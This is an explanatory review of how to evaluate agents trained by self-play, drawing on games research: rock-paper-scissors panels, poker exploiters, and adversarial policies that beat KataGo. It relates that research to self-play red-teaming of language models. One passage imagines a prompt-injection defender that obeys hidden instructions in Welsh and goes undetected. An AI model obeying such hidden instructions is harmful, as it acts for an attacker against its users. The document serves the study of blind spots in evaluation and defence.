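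They applied this to simulated robots that gather food and then collide, and the robot with more energy wins. Each comparison took 288 games, with 144 food arrangements each played from both starting sides. In 13 runs of 500 generations, the lists reached an average length of about 15.

A long list proves that a run produced a series of leaders, each able to beat all the earlier ones on the list. But Miconi and Channon point out that the latest member may still lose to an old leader that never joined the list. The length of the list is also a poor measure of skill. When Stanley and Miikkulainen started with large neural networks and gradually removed connections, the robots improved in many small steps and the lists grew to about 23 members. Yet on average the best robots from those runs could get only 57% of the way up the lists from the original 13 runs.

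### Robots over 150,000 generations

Earlier co-evolution experiments with robots ran for only a few hundred generations and found no lasting global progress. Simione and Nolfi ran theirs for 150,000 generations, with populations of 80 predators and 80 prey. The simulated predators had 100 seconds to touch their prey in a walled arena three meters square.

The researchers compared three training methods, with five runs of each. In the plain method, every robot was scored against all 80 current opponents. In the new method, ten robots evolved against ten varied opponents for 100 generations and then faced all 80. Robots that improved against the ten but got worse against the rest tended to be replaced. A simplified version of the new method did less to vary the opponents and gave no extra credit for doing well against strong ones.

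With the new method, the final predators scored about 0.25 against prey from their own generation and about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. The predators are the same in both matches, so the difference reflects improvement in the prey rather than in the predators. Likewise, the final prey scored about 0.75 against current predators and 0.9 against the old ones, which means that the predators improved too.

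To test for global progress, Simione and Nolfi matched opponents from the last generation against individuals from successive earlier generations. With the new method, predators kept improving significantly until generation 80,000 and prey until generation 120,000. The simplified method gave similar figures. The plain method showed no evidence of historical or global progress, even after 150,000 generations. The results followed the same pattern with an obstacle in the arena.

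These tests only estimate global progress, since the last generation belongs to the same run. The generations at which progress stopped are also approximate, because they rest on five runs and many significance tests. Matches between robots from different methods are better evidence. Predators from the new method did better against prey from the plain method than against prey from their own, and the same was true with the roles reversed. So the new method produced opponents that were harder to beat, and this result didn't depend on a single run's history.

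### Thirty badminton players

*ShuttleArena* (Ding, 2026) used past checkpoints both to train agents and to test them. The agents played single rallies of badminton in a physics simulator. For the first three million training steps, they mostly faced their own recent checkpoints. For the next three million, 70% of their opponents were checkpoints from across the run's history, weighted toward later ones, and 10% were simple hand-written players. Ding froze 30 checkpoints, one every 200,000 steps, and used them as opponents in a grid of matches with 200 rallies per cell.

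Later checkpoints usually beat earlier ones. In a separate test of 1,000 rallies, the final checkpoint beat the one from the halfway point 86.5% of the time. But in some patches of the grid, results depended on the pairing rather than the order of training, which Ding attributes to differences in style. With 200 rallies, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. About one such cell in twenty will be off by more than that through luck, so a single surprising cell means little. A patch of them is harder to attribute to luck, although the grid covers only one training run.

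Ding repeated the comparison of training schedules in five runs. Agents that trained only against recent checkpoints stopped improving at around three million steps, while those that switched to a wider range of opponents kept improving until five or six million. This is evidence that old checkpoints are useful for training. But part of the gain may come from familiarity, because the wider schedule trained agents on the same kind of opponents that Ding used to rate them.

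The final checkpoint's margin over the halfway one also depended on the simulator's settings. With the same two agents, the final checkpoint won only 54% of rallies when Ding reduced air drag by 20%, but 96.3% when Ding removed a rule that makes players miss very fast shots. It beat the halfway checkpoint under all seven settings that Ding tried, so the ranking was more reliable than the margin.

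### Weaknesses that every checkpoint shares

The main objection to using past checkpoints is that they tend to share the current model's blind spots. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues, 2022) defines self-play partly by the requirement that every opponent in the pool derive, at least indirectly, from the model in training. Training does little to correct a weakness that none of these opponents exploits, so the weakness can last from the first checkpoint to the last.

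For example, suppose a laboratory trains an attacker and a defender on prompt injection. Every version of the attacker writes its hidden instructions in English, and every version of the defender would obey hidden instructions in Welsh. The laboratory tests all the attackers against all the defenders and finds steady historical progress on both sides. The results would be the same if the defenders resisted every attack in Welsh, so no rating or other statistic calculated from them can reveal the weakness. Adding more matches or checkpoints would not reveal it either. The same could happen in debate if every version of a debater overlooked the same type of false argument.

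Miconi and Channon found a case in which results within a run were misleading. They evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks, which competed to get closest to a cube. They took 50 leaders from each of the two populations in each of two runs. Several leaders in one population beat all 50 opponents from their own run. The researchers then counted each leader's wins against 150 opponents, including those from the other run. Of the leaders that had beaten all 50, two beat nearly all 150, while others did much worse.

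Records within a run were even more misleading when used to compare populations. One population had several leaders with perfect records in their own run and another had none, yet the second did much better against the wider set of opponents. Two runs can't show how often such reversals happen, but they do show that a record within one run can favor the wrong model. Miconi and Channon compare relying on such records to confusing the training set with the test set.

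### Opponents from separate runs

Taking the opponents from other training runs is a partial remedy. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* recommends using a fixed set of the best opponents from independent runs to estimate how good an agent is and to track global progress.

Stanley and Miikkulainen matched the best robot from each of their 13 runs against the dominance lists from the other 12. By definition, each robot could beat every robot below it on its own list. On the other lists, the robots got 91% of the way up on average, with the best run reaching 99.6% and the worst 79.4%. Testing each robot only against those below it on its own list would not have revealed this difference.

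Opponents from several runs also allow a fairer comparison of training methods. Ding compared agents trained with and without an extra learning signal for where to move after a shot. Both agents played checkpoints from both runs, so neither faced only opponents from its own run. After 3.2 million steps, the agent with the extra signal was rated about 1,660 and the other 1,506. But Ding did only one run of each kind, so some of the gap could be ordinary variation between runs.

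Separate runs help with weaknesses that arise by chance in one run, but not with those that have a common cause. The robots in these experiments started with random neural networks, so different runs could develop quite differently. Language models usually start self-play from a pretrained model that already has extensive knowledge and many habits. If a laboratory starts two runs from the same pretrained model and changes only the random seed, the attackers in both may write only in English. The laboratory could also vary the pretrained model, the instructions and the rewards, but each additional run costs about as much as the first.

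Hand-written opponents don't come from any training run. Casas describes an early example from 2001, in which Jason Noble and Richard Watson evolved poker players and included a few hand-written strategies among the players' opponents. These strategies weren't especially good, but they gave the researchers a fixed point of comparison.

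## How well does a panel of independently built opponents work?

Opponents written by different people are less likely to share a blind spot than checkpoints from one training run. Some of the most detailed evidence on what a panel of such opponents can measure comes from rock-paper-scissors, where researchers have published how 43 contest programs fare against one another and against a range of learning agents.

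### Forty-three programs from old contests

In the early 2000s, Darse Billings ran two contests for programs that play rock-paper-scissors in matches of 1,000 throws. A program can use every earlier throw in the match but doesn't know which program it is facing. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) made 43 of these programs into a benchmark. Competitors submitted 25 of them, and the other 18 are "seed" programs, some deliberately weak. One seed program always plays rock, another follows the digits of pi, and a third plays whatever would have beaten its opponent's last throw.

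The strong programs try to predict their opponent. Iocaine Powder, which won the first contest, makes several predictions, for example by counting the opponent's throws or by looking for earlier points in the match that resemble the current one. If it predicts rock, the direct reply is paper. But an opponent that predicts paper will play scissors, so Iocaine Powder also evaluates rock as a reply, and it carries this reasoning further. It then uses whichever combination of prediction and reply has worked best so far. Greenberg, which won the second contest, extends this design with more predictors.

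### Two scores

A player gets 1 point for winning a throw, −1 for losing and 0 for a tie, so a match score can range from −1,000 to 1,000. Lanctot and colleagues report each player's average return, which is its mean score against the 43 programs, and its worst loss, which is the most points it loses to any one of them. They call the worst loss "within-population exploitability" because it estimates exploitability using only members of the panel.

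| Player | How it plays or learned | Average return | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | Hand-written | 288.15 | 3.65 |
| PopRL | Trained against the panel and a copy of itself | 258.00 | 10.98 |
| Iocaine Powder | Hand-written | 255.00 | 5.01 |
| Chinchilla 70B | Language model, not trained on the game | 201.00 | 45.80 |
| Regret minimizer | Adjusts its play during the match | 164.77 | 16.27 |
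| IMPALA | Trained only against a copy of itself | 16.43 | 9.30 |
| Random play | Each throw with probability one third | 0.00 | 9.31 |
| Always paper | Fixed | −613.50 | 999.20 |

Random play shows why a player needs both scores. It wins, ties and loses equally often whatever its opponent does, so its expected result is (1 + 0 − 1)/3 = 0 per throw. No opponent can exploit it, but on average it also earns nothing from the program that always plays rock, which a player of paper would beat 1,000 times in a row. To earn more than zero, a player has to notice a pattern and depart from random play, and a cleverer opponent may then predict its moves. In the extreme case, a player that always plays paper takes every point from the rock program but loses almost every point to its worst opponent.

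A program with a good average return can still lose badly to a particular opponent. Russrocker4, a hand-written program, has the eighth-best average return of the 43, at 172, but loses to one opponent by 530 points.

An average can also hide an improvement. Lanctot and colleagues tested four sizes of Chinchilla, an older DeepMind language model, by asking each to guess the opponent's next throw from the history of the match. From the 7-billion-parameter version to the 70-billion-parameter version, the average return rose only from 198.6 to 201.0, while the worst loss fell from 165.4 to 45.8. The larger model did better against nine of the ten highest-ranked programs but won much less from a few weak ones, such as Inocencio, against which it won 382 points instead of 793.

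Weak opponents dominate this average because a player can win so many points from them. Six of the 43 programs each lost more than 800 points to the largest Chinchilla model, and together they account for about two thirds of its total. The model lost on average to 15 others, though a few of those losses are small enough to be luck.

Lanctot and colleagues also combine the two scores by subtracting the worst loss from the average return. Greenberg comes first with 284.5. The combined score only partly solves the problem of random play, since the contest program that plays at random ranks 17th, ahead of 26 programs that at least sometimes beat an opponent by a wide margin or follow a plan. How much each score should count depends on what the tester wants to know.

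Estimating the worst loss reliably takes more matches than estimating the average. In theory, random play has a worst loss of zero. The random program from the contest had a worst loss of 1.2 over 1,000 matches per opponent, but the random player in the table had one of 9.31 over far fewer. Lanctot and colleagues attribute this partly to taking the maximum of noisy results. Luck moves the score of a match of 1,000 random throws by about 26 points either way. Averaging 50 matches reduces that to about 3.7, but the largest of 43 such averages will still be around 8 even if no opponent has any advantage. Small differences in worst loss between the learners in the table therefore mean little.

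### How the learners did

IMPALA is a reinforcement learning algorithm from DeepMind. When two IMPALA agents trained only against each other, the best result over 600,000 matches was an average return of 16.43, close to that of random play. Random play is the Nash equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, so in one sense the training worked, but the agent had learned almost nothing about exploiting other players. The researchers needed outside opponents to discover this, because an agent's average score against an equal copy of itself is always zero.

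A Q-learning agent, which uses a simpler method, also did about as well as random play. Its average return was −0.52 and its worst loss was 8.62, which gives a combined score of −9.14. Lanctot and colleagues print the combined score as 8.10, probably because of an arithmetic error, and so make the agent look slightly better than random play.

The regret minimizer did best among the agents that trained without the panel. It tracks how well some simple rules, such as "play what beats the opponent's last throw", would have done so far in the match, and shifts towards the better ones. Because it adapts during the match, it can exploit weak programs it has never played.

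PopRL has the highest combined score of any learner, just below Iocaine Powder's, but it trained against the same 43 programs used to score it. A separate experiment suggests how much this can raise a score. An IMPALA agent that trained against all 43 programs reached an average return of about 220. When the researchers trained it against 33 and tested it on the other ten, repeating this with 50 different choices of the ten, the average was 120 to 130. Some of the skill carried over to new opponents, but the score fell by over 40%. PopRL's 258 is a training score like the 220, so a fair comparison with the regret minimizer would use programs that neither had played before.

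### What the 43 programs missed

To see how well the panel measures exploitability, Lanctot and colleagues trained eight learning agents against each of the 43 programs separately and recorded the largest win by any of the eight. On average, the best trained exploiter won 420.3 points and the best panel member won 316.1, or 75.2% as much. For most programs, the share was between 50% and 100%. Because training exploiters takes far more computing, the researchers considered this close enough to use the panel alone in their remaining tests.

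The 75.2% figure somewhat overstates how well the panel works. It is the ratio of the two averages, so programs that lose by hundreds of points count most, and almost any competent opponent can find the flaw in a program that always plays rock. The trained exploiters were also fairly basic and could look back at most ten throws, so stronger ones might have won more. A safety team would care most about the strongest programs, and an average over all 43 gives little information about them.

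The panel is also less varied than 43 unrelated programs would be. Marble and Granite have average returns of 148.7 and 149.3 and worst losses of 241.0 and 241.8. Piedra and Sweetrock are just as close to each other. Some competitors submitted two entries, and Greenberg builds on Iocaine Powder. Near-copies like these add matches to the test but little information, as near-copies among checkpoints do.

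To measure how much the programs have in common, the researchers trained a neural network to predict the next throw of 30 programs chosen at random, without telling it which program was playing. In games among those 30, it was right 69.1% of the time. In games among the 13 programs left out, its accuracy fell to 55.7%, well above the one third that guessing would give. Most of the drop came from having to predict the throws of a new program, since accuracy was 67.4% when only the opponent was new. So independent programmers came up with some of the same ideas, but each left-out program also did things that the network could not have learned from the others.

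### Evolved programs against human ones

In Core War, Kumar and colleagues used hundreds of human-written programs in two ways, first as training targets and then as a held-out test.

In the first experiment, a language model spent 1,000 steps evolving programs against each of 294 human programs, one at a time. Together, the resulting specialists beat or tied 283 of the 294, or 96%. The language model's first attempts, without any evolution, beat only 1.7% on average. But all 294 had been training targets, and the 96% counts every human program that at least one specialist beat or tied. Reaching that rate in practice would require knowing each opponent in advance and choosing the right specialist for it. A single specialist beat or tied only about 28%, as mentioned earlier.

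The second experiment used the full method, with many rounds of evolution. Kumar and colleagues started 96 runs from different human programs. They scored the winner of each round by the share of 317 human programs that it beat or tied, but did not use these scores to guide the evolution. The average share rose over successive rounds, whether a new program had to beat only its immediate predecessor or more of its predecessors. One program they chose as an example beat 80% of the human programs and tied another 4%.

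Because the human programs stayed the same and did not guide the evolution, this rise is good evidence that self-play can produce general skill. Runs with up to ten earlier winners as opponents also contained 77% fewer rock-paper-scissors cycles than runs with one.

The human programs come from public code collections, so the language model may have seen some of them before the experiment. Published panels generally have this problem. It probably matters little here, because the model's unaided programs lost to nearly all of the human ones.

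The researchers also used the human panel to compare how the evolved programs behaved. They treated each program's results against all 317 opponents as a profile. Over the rounds, profiles from different runs became more alike, although the programs' source code stayed as varied as before. The effect was weak and appeared only when they pooled many runs. Still, it is a warning that a panel built from separate runs of one method may contain opponents that play increasingly alike even though their code differs.

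### Outside opponents in larger games

Large game projects have usually combined outside opponents with their own checkpoints, because an outside opponent is useful only if it is close enough in strength to the system being trained. One example is OpenAI Five, which in 2019 beat the world champions at Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the developers tracked the system's progress over ten months of training.

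They used TrueSkill, a rating system similar to Elo, with a scale on which a gap of 8.3 points means the stronger side wins about 80% of games. Random play was set at zero. A hand-written program that could beat beginners scored about 105, and the version that beat the champions scored 254. That gap of about 149 points is 18 times 8.3, so the champion version would win essentially every game against the hand-written program, and so would many earlier versions. Matches against the hand-written program would therefore not show further improvement.

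The developers filled the gap with a ladder of 83 frozen agents with fixed ratings. Each new version played only agents within about 10 points of its own rating. After 750 games, the developers recorded its rating and moved on to the next version, which gave them a rating update roughly every two hours. But most of the 83 agents came from OpenAI Five's own training history, so the ladder shares the weaknesses of any panel of checkpoints. Its ratings are also accurate only if rating gaps add up correctly over many steps, which the sections above give reasons to doubt.

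The test changed even though the agents were frozen, because Dota 2 itself was updated. Older agents had to play on new versions of the game that they had not trained on. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that this inflated the ratings of newer agents, which had trained on the version used for testing.

For a more independent check, OpenAI let the public play against the system for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. People abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, sometimes before play had properly begun. Without those games, its win rate was 99.0%. Its 42 losses were to 29 teams, so some teams beat it more than once.

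AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, trained in a league of agents that kept adapting to one another. Its developers tested it online against human players, who had not been part of the league. According to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, it ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked players. Human players are about as independent as opponents can be, but they aren't fixed, because they learn new strategies and different people play from one month to the next. Lanctot and colleagues point out that in Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft, people or other programs could find strategies that consistently beat agents with excellent win rates.

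The Go matches that *Re-evaluating Evaluation* analyzed included only one program from outside the AlphaGo family, Zen, and the cycle described earlier depended on it. Without Zen, one of the two AlphaGo versions in that cycle would simply have looked better than the other.

### A perfect player as the zero point

Hex is a board game in which two players each try to connect their own pair of opposite sides with a chain of pieces. A program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9 by 9, which makes it an unusually good anchor. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 models on boards of different sizes, saved 2,800 snapshots, and set MoHex's Elo rating at zero. A model rated −50 is therefore almost perfect, while one rated −1,000 is far from it. Without MoHex, Jones could have identified the best model but not how much it could still improve.

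MoHex played only the strongest models, which performed as well as it did. The other ratings come from matches among the models, with 1,024 games per pair. Weaker models would have lost nearly every game to MoHex, so those games would have taken time without showing which weak models were better. MoHex, a perfect player, therefore sets the zero point, but the gaps between ratings depend on matches among models that all learned by the same method.

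A model that matches MoHex is a champion in Zhou and Riis's sense but not necessarily an expert, because games that start from an empty board reach only some of the possible positions.

### Unfamiliar partners

The examples so far are contests, but held-out players can also test how an agent cooperates. Melting Pot, an open-source test suite from DeepMind, places groups of agents in simulated social situations that test qualities such as trust and reciprocity as well as competition. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) calls the developer's own agents the "focal population" and the suite's agents, which the focal agents have not encountered before, the "background population". In a typical test, the two groups share one environment.

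The developer's agents may practice in the environment without limit before the test. If an agent then does well with the partners it trained with but badly with the background population, the unfamiliar partners are the likely reason. If the test also changed the environment, either change could explain the failure. The same design would suit a red-teaming test in which the defender knows the task and the tools but has never seen the attacker.

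Building such a suite by hand would take a lot of work. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) used reinforcement learning to reduce that work and quickly produced about 85 test scenarios. The developers expect later versions to include stronger background agents as learning methods improve. But agents that come from the same kind of training as the ones under test may share their habits, even if the two groups never met in training. That makes them less independent than the rock-paper-scissors panel, where different people wrote most of the programs by hand. Scores on an updated panel also aren't directly comparable with scores on the old one.

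### A panel as a sample

A player's average score against a panel is usually used to estimate how it would do against all the opponents it might face. In *Measuring Generalization Performance in Co-evolutionary Learning* (2008), Chong, Tiño and Yao proposed treating the panel as a random sample of those opponents. A tester can then calculate how far the player's average against the panel is likely to be from its average against all of them.

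Their calculation uses Chebyshev's inequality, a general result about averages. Suppose the tester draws N opponents independently, and the results against different opponents have variance σ². The chance that the panel's average misses the true average by at least ε is then at most σ²/(Nε²). The tester doesn't know σ², but it has a ceiling. If all results lie within a range of width R, the variance is largest when half of them are at each end, and it then equals R²/4. This gives

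P(error ≥ ε) ≤ R² / (4Nε²)

For win rates, R is 1. With 500 opponents and an error of ten percentage points, the bound is 1/(4 × 500 × 0.01), or 5%, so the tester can be at least 95% sure that the true win rate is within ten points of the measured one. Halving the error to five points takes 2,000 opponents, four times as many. With 43 opponents, the tester can be 95% sure only that the error is below about 34 points.

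The size of the population doesn't appear in the formula, so 500 opponents are as good a sample of a trillion strategies as of a million. The formula also applies regardless of how the player learned or what kind of game it is. Because it is so general, the bound is very cautious. Chong and colleagues checked it on a version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma with 59,049 possible strategies, few enough to play against all of them. With 1,000 sampled opponents, the typical error was already smaller than the bound for 10,000. In a later paper, Chong, Tiňo and colleagues call the resulting confidence limits unnecessarily loose.

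A tester can tighten the bound by estimating the variance from a second, separate sample of opponents. In one example, on a scale from 0 to 100, the ceiling on the variance was 2,500, and the estimate, including a generous safety margin, was 1,737. Using the estimate instead of the ceiling lowers the bound by about 30%, although the tester must also allow for a small chance that the estimate is too low.

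In these calculations, N is the number of opponents, not matches. Chinchilla's results against the 43 rock-paper-scissors programs range from −46 to 1,000. If the 43 were a random sample, its average return of 201 would have a standard error of about 50 points. Ten thousand more matches against the same programs would hardly reduce that error, because the uncertainty comes from which programs are in the panel. Two players that face the same panel can often be compared more precisely, since an unusually easy set of opponents raises both scores.

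### Which opponents to sample from

The theory is difficult to apply mainly because the 43 programs are not a random sample of any particular population. Chong and colleagues define the true average relative to a chosen distribution of opponents, and warn that a different distribution can change which player ranks first. Random strategies are often poor, so a tester may prefer a sample of good opponents. Chong and colleagues built such a sample by running many large searches and keeping the best strategy from each. Their evolved players scored lower against these opponents than against random ones.

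*The performance profile* (2016) suggests reporting results separately for opponents of different difficulty. In tests on the board game Othello and the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a single average hid a difference between training methods. Players evolved against random opponents did well against mediocre ones, while players trained by co-evolution or a form of reinforcement learning did better against strong ones.

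The population view also makes failures of self-play directly visible. In the simplest prisoner's dilemma that Chong and colleagues studied, each player repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and only 32 strategies exist. They evolved players against one another for 300 generations. The best player in the evolving population outscored its opponent in about 52% of matches against all possible strategies at the start, but only about 19% at the end. Once the players had all come to cooperate, their scores could no longer separate careful cooperators from unconditional ones. Many of the populations then drifted towards unconditional cooperation, which other strategies can exploit.

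Part of this drop comes from the choice of score. A player that always cooperates can never earn more than its opponent, so it never counts as a winner, even when both do well. Average payoff fell much less, from 3.06 to 2.81 on a scale from 0 to 5.

Even a random sample of opponents can support only limited claims about rare ones. If 1% of the population can beat a player badly, a random panel of 43 has about a 65% chance (0.99^43) of including none of them. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, a tester needs 299 opponents. In the public games against OpenAI Five, only 29 of the 3,193 teams ever beat it. If OpenAI had invited 43 of those teams at random, there is about a 67% chance that none of the 29 would have been included, and the system would then have looked unbeatable. These odds apply to opponents chosen at random, not to an attacker who searches for a weakness.

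## What does an opponent trained to win find that a fixed panel misses?

An opponent trained to beat one frozen agent often finds a severe weakness that a fixed panel missed. In repeated rock-paper-scissors, the panel did fairly well: its best members won 75.2% as much as the best trained exploiters. The gap is much wider in Go, poker and Pokémon, where agents with excellent records against ordinary opponents lose heavily to exploiters, some of which are otherwise poor players.

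### Best response and exploitability

Let u(σ, π) be the average score that a strategy σ earns against a frozen strategy π. The best response to π is whichever σ earns the most, and the exploitability of π depends on how much that is:

best response to π = the σ that maximizes u(σ, π)

exploitability of π = (the maximum of u(σ, π) over all σ) − v

Here v is the score that σ's side would get if both sides played perfectly. It is zero in any zero-sum game that gives both players the same options, or 50% if the score is a win rate. So if an opponent wins 97% of its games against an agent in such a game, the agent's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points.

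Take a rock-paper-scissors player who throws rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. An opponent who always makes the same throw can expect, per throw:

- rock: 0.50 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) + 0.25 × 1 = 0
- paper: 0.50 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.25
- scissors: 0.50 × (−1) + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = −0.25

The best response is to throw paper every time, and the player's exploitability is 0.25 points per throw, or 250 points over 1,000 throws. Mixing different throws can't do better, because a mixture's score is a weighted average of the scores for rock, paper and scissors.

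Suppose a tester has a panel of three opponents, one that always throws rock, one that always throws scissors and one that throws at random. Against this player they average 0, −0.25 and 0, so the panel shows no weakness. It would show one only if it included an opponent that throws paper more often than scissors.

In rock-paper-scissors, always throwing paper loses to almost anyone else who is paying attention, so an exploiter's success is evidence about its target but only weak evidence of the exploiter's general skill.

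### Exact calculation

Fixing one player's strategy turns a two-player game into a one-player problem. In a small card game, a computer can solve that problem exactly by working backwards from the end of the hand. At each decision, it calculates the probability of each hand the opponent could hold, given the opponent's bets so far, and picks the action with the highest average payoff.

In *NashPG*, a paper on training agents to approach a Nash equilibrium, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used exact calculation for four small games. Kuhn poker, a toy version of poker, has 12 distinct situations in which a player must decide. Leduc poker has 936, and the two largest, both board games in which players can't see each other's moves, have more than 20 million each.

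The method becomes impractical somewhere around full-sized poker. Researchers have calculated exploitability for limit Texas hold'em, which has fixed bet sizes and about 10^14 decision points. In no-limit hold'em a player can bet any number of chips, and the version that programs play in competition has more than 10^160 decision points. No computer can go through them all, so testers can only calculate a lower bound on exploitability.

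### Local best response

A restricted search can supply such a bound with little computation. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced local best response, a method that plays ordinary hands of poker against a frozen program and makes each decision in two stages.

It first estimates what the program is holding. There are 1,326 possible two-card hands, and the method starts by treating all those that don't include any of its own cards as equally likely. Each time the program acts, the method calculates how often the program would take that action with each possible hand, and updates the probabilities using Bayes' rule. If the program raises 80% of the time with a strong hand and 10% of the time with a weak one, a raise makes each strong hand eight times as likely relative to each weak one.

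Then it picks an action by looking a single step ahead. It assumes that unless the program folds immediately, nobody will bet again for the rest of the hand. When nobody has bet yet in the current round, the value of a bet of size b is

F × P + (1 − F) × (W × (P + b) − (1 − W) × b)

where P is the pot, F is the chance that the program folds, and W is the chance of winning against the hands it would not fold. Suppose the pot is 100 chips, a bet of 100 makes the program fold 40% of the time, and W is 45%. The bet is worth 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × (0.45 × 200 − 0.55 × 100) = 61 chips. If the chance of winning without betting is 55%, checking is worth 55, so the method bets.

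Local best response plays legal poker, so on average it can't win more than a true best response would. Its average winnings are therefore a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

Lisý and Bowling tested four programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, including Slumbot and Act1, which placed second and third in 2016. They measured results in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand. In each match among the top three programs of 2016, the margin was under 24. A program that folds every hand loses 750. The table shows how much each program lost to local best response, which could choose from 56 bet sizes.

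| Program | Exploiter may bet in all four rounds | Exploiter may bet only in the last two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 619 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 574 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 763 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 2,429 | 3,302 |

Even after allowing for sampling error, every program lost at least 3,180 in the right-hand column, more than four times what a player would lose by folding every hand. Slumbot had beaten Act1 in the competition but was more exploitable.

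The competition was unlikely to reveal this weakness, because the leading programs shared it, even though different teams had built them. The developers had made the game small enough to solve by grouping similar hands together and treating each group as one hand. Local best response uses its exact cards, and it could win most of this money with only one extra option, a bet equal to the pot.

The two columns also rank the programs in opposite ways. Act1 looks like the most exploitable program when the exploiter can bet from the start, and the least exploitable when the exploiter waits. An exploiter that can bet from the start bets too much too early, so its opponent folds while the pot is still small. All these numbers are valid lower bounds on exploitability, so for each program the larger one is closer to the true value.

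### A learned exploiter

Local best response depends on assumptions specific to poker, such as the guess that nobody will bet again. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) replaced those assumptions with learning, which made the approach usable in other games. Its method resembles AlphaZero's training, except that only one side learns.

1. The tester freezes the target and gives the exploiter its own policy and value networks.
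2. On its turn, the exploiter accounts for anything it can't see. In a card game it samples a hand that the target might hold, with more weight on hands that fit the target's earlier actions. In Go there is nothing hidden, so it skips this step.
3. It searches ahead through possible continuations. At its own turns in the search it tries the moves that look most promising. At the target's turns it uses the target's actual move probabilities.
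4. It plays the move that the search favored. The networks then train on the search's choices and the results of finished games.
5. After many games, the tester stops the learning and measures the exploiter's score in new games.

Step 3 is the main difference from self-play. In self-play, a searching agent predicts its opponent's moves with its own network, so it assumes both sides play alike. An exploiter with access to the target's real tendencies can steer toward positions the target handles badly, even if a sensible player would easily escape them.

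In Go, an opponent trained this way beat a replica of AlphaZero in 90% of games when the replica played without searching ahead, and in 65% when the replica ran 800 search steps per move. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimate that the replica with 800 steps played at least as well as a top-200 professional, and perhaps better than any human.

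### KataGo and the amateurs

Wang and colleagues applied a similar method to KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Their adversary could query KataGo's network about any position but couldn't inspect its weights. The adversary began with random networks and would have lost every game to the full program, so the researchers first trained it against early KataGo checkpoints. Whenever the adversary's win rate passed a threshold, they moved on to a later checkpoint, and eventually they gave KataGo more search.

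Training the first adversary took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one Nvidia V100 GPU, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo with search turned off, a version that still plays about as well as a top-100 European player. It won by reaching positions in which KataGo passed too early, ending the game while the adversary was ahead on points. When Wang and colleagues added a rule to KataGo that blocked such passes, the adversary lost all 1,000 games against it.

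A tester who had kept that adversary as a fixed opponent would have rated the patched KataGo as safe. But when the researchers ran the same training method against the patched version, they got a second adversary that plays quite differently. It induces KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the whole ring. KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Training the second adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of KataGo's compute budget.

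| KataGo's search steps per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo with 4,096 search steps is already much stronger than the best human players. More search helps, but it is not a practical defense because ten million steps take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

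Both adversaries beat KataGo but lose to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats, so the three form a cycle. This seems to conflict with the spinning-top picture of Czarnecki and colleagues, in which cycles become rare at the highest skill levels, but their samples consisted mostly of standard search programs, none of which had learned to beat one particular player. A game can look almost perfectly transitive among ordinary players and still contain a cycle that is found only by a deliberate search.

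Go players had used KataGo for practice games and analysis since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited these weaknesses, even though they were a larger and more varied group of opponents than any laboratory could assemble. Once the exploit was known, it was easy to copy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server without help from a computer. The researcher even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

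### Defenses against old and new attackers

From December 2022, KataGo's training run started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with these rings. By May 2023, the second adversary won none of 50 games against the latest version, even when that version used only 32 search steps. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against the newer networks, after which it won 47% of 400 games against the same version at 4,096 steps.

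In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined whether stronger defenses would last. They tested later versions of KataGo, which had trained on many more ring positions. They also put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns learning to beat each other. In case the weakness came from KataGo's design, they trained a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network.

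| Defense | Old attacker's win rate | A new attacker's win rate | Defender's search steps against the new attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions | 0% | 91% | 512 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Under 5% | 81% | 512 |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% | 78% | 65,536 |

Training the new attackers in the first two rows took about 6% and less than 5%, respectively, of the compute used to train the programs they beat.

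The nine-round experiment closely resembles self-play red-teaming, and its matches between checkpoints looked encouraging. With at least a little search, each defender usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all the earlier ones. Each attacker could also beat the earlier defenders. A cross-play table can show this progress over earlier opponents, and the final defender would have seemed nearly unbeatable against a panel of the first eight attackers. But the attacker that won 81% began from an early version of Wang and colleagues' adversary and never played any of the intermediate defenders.

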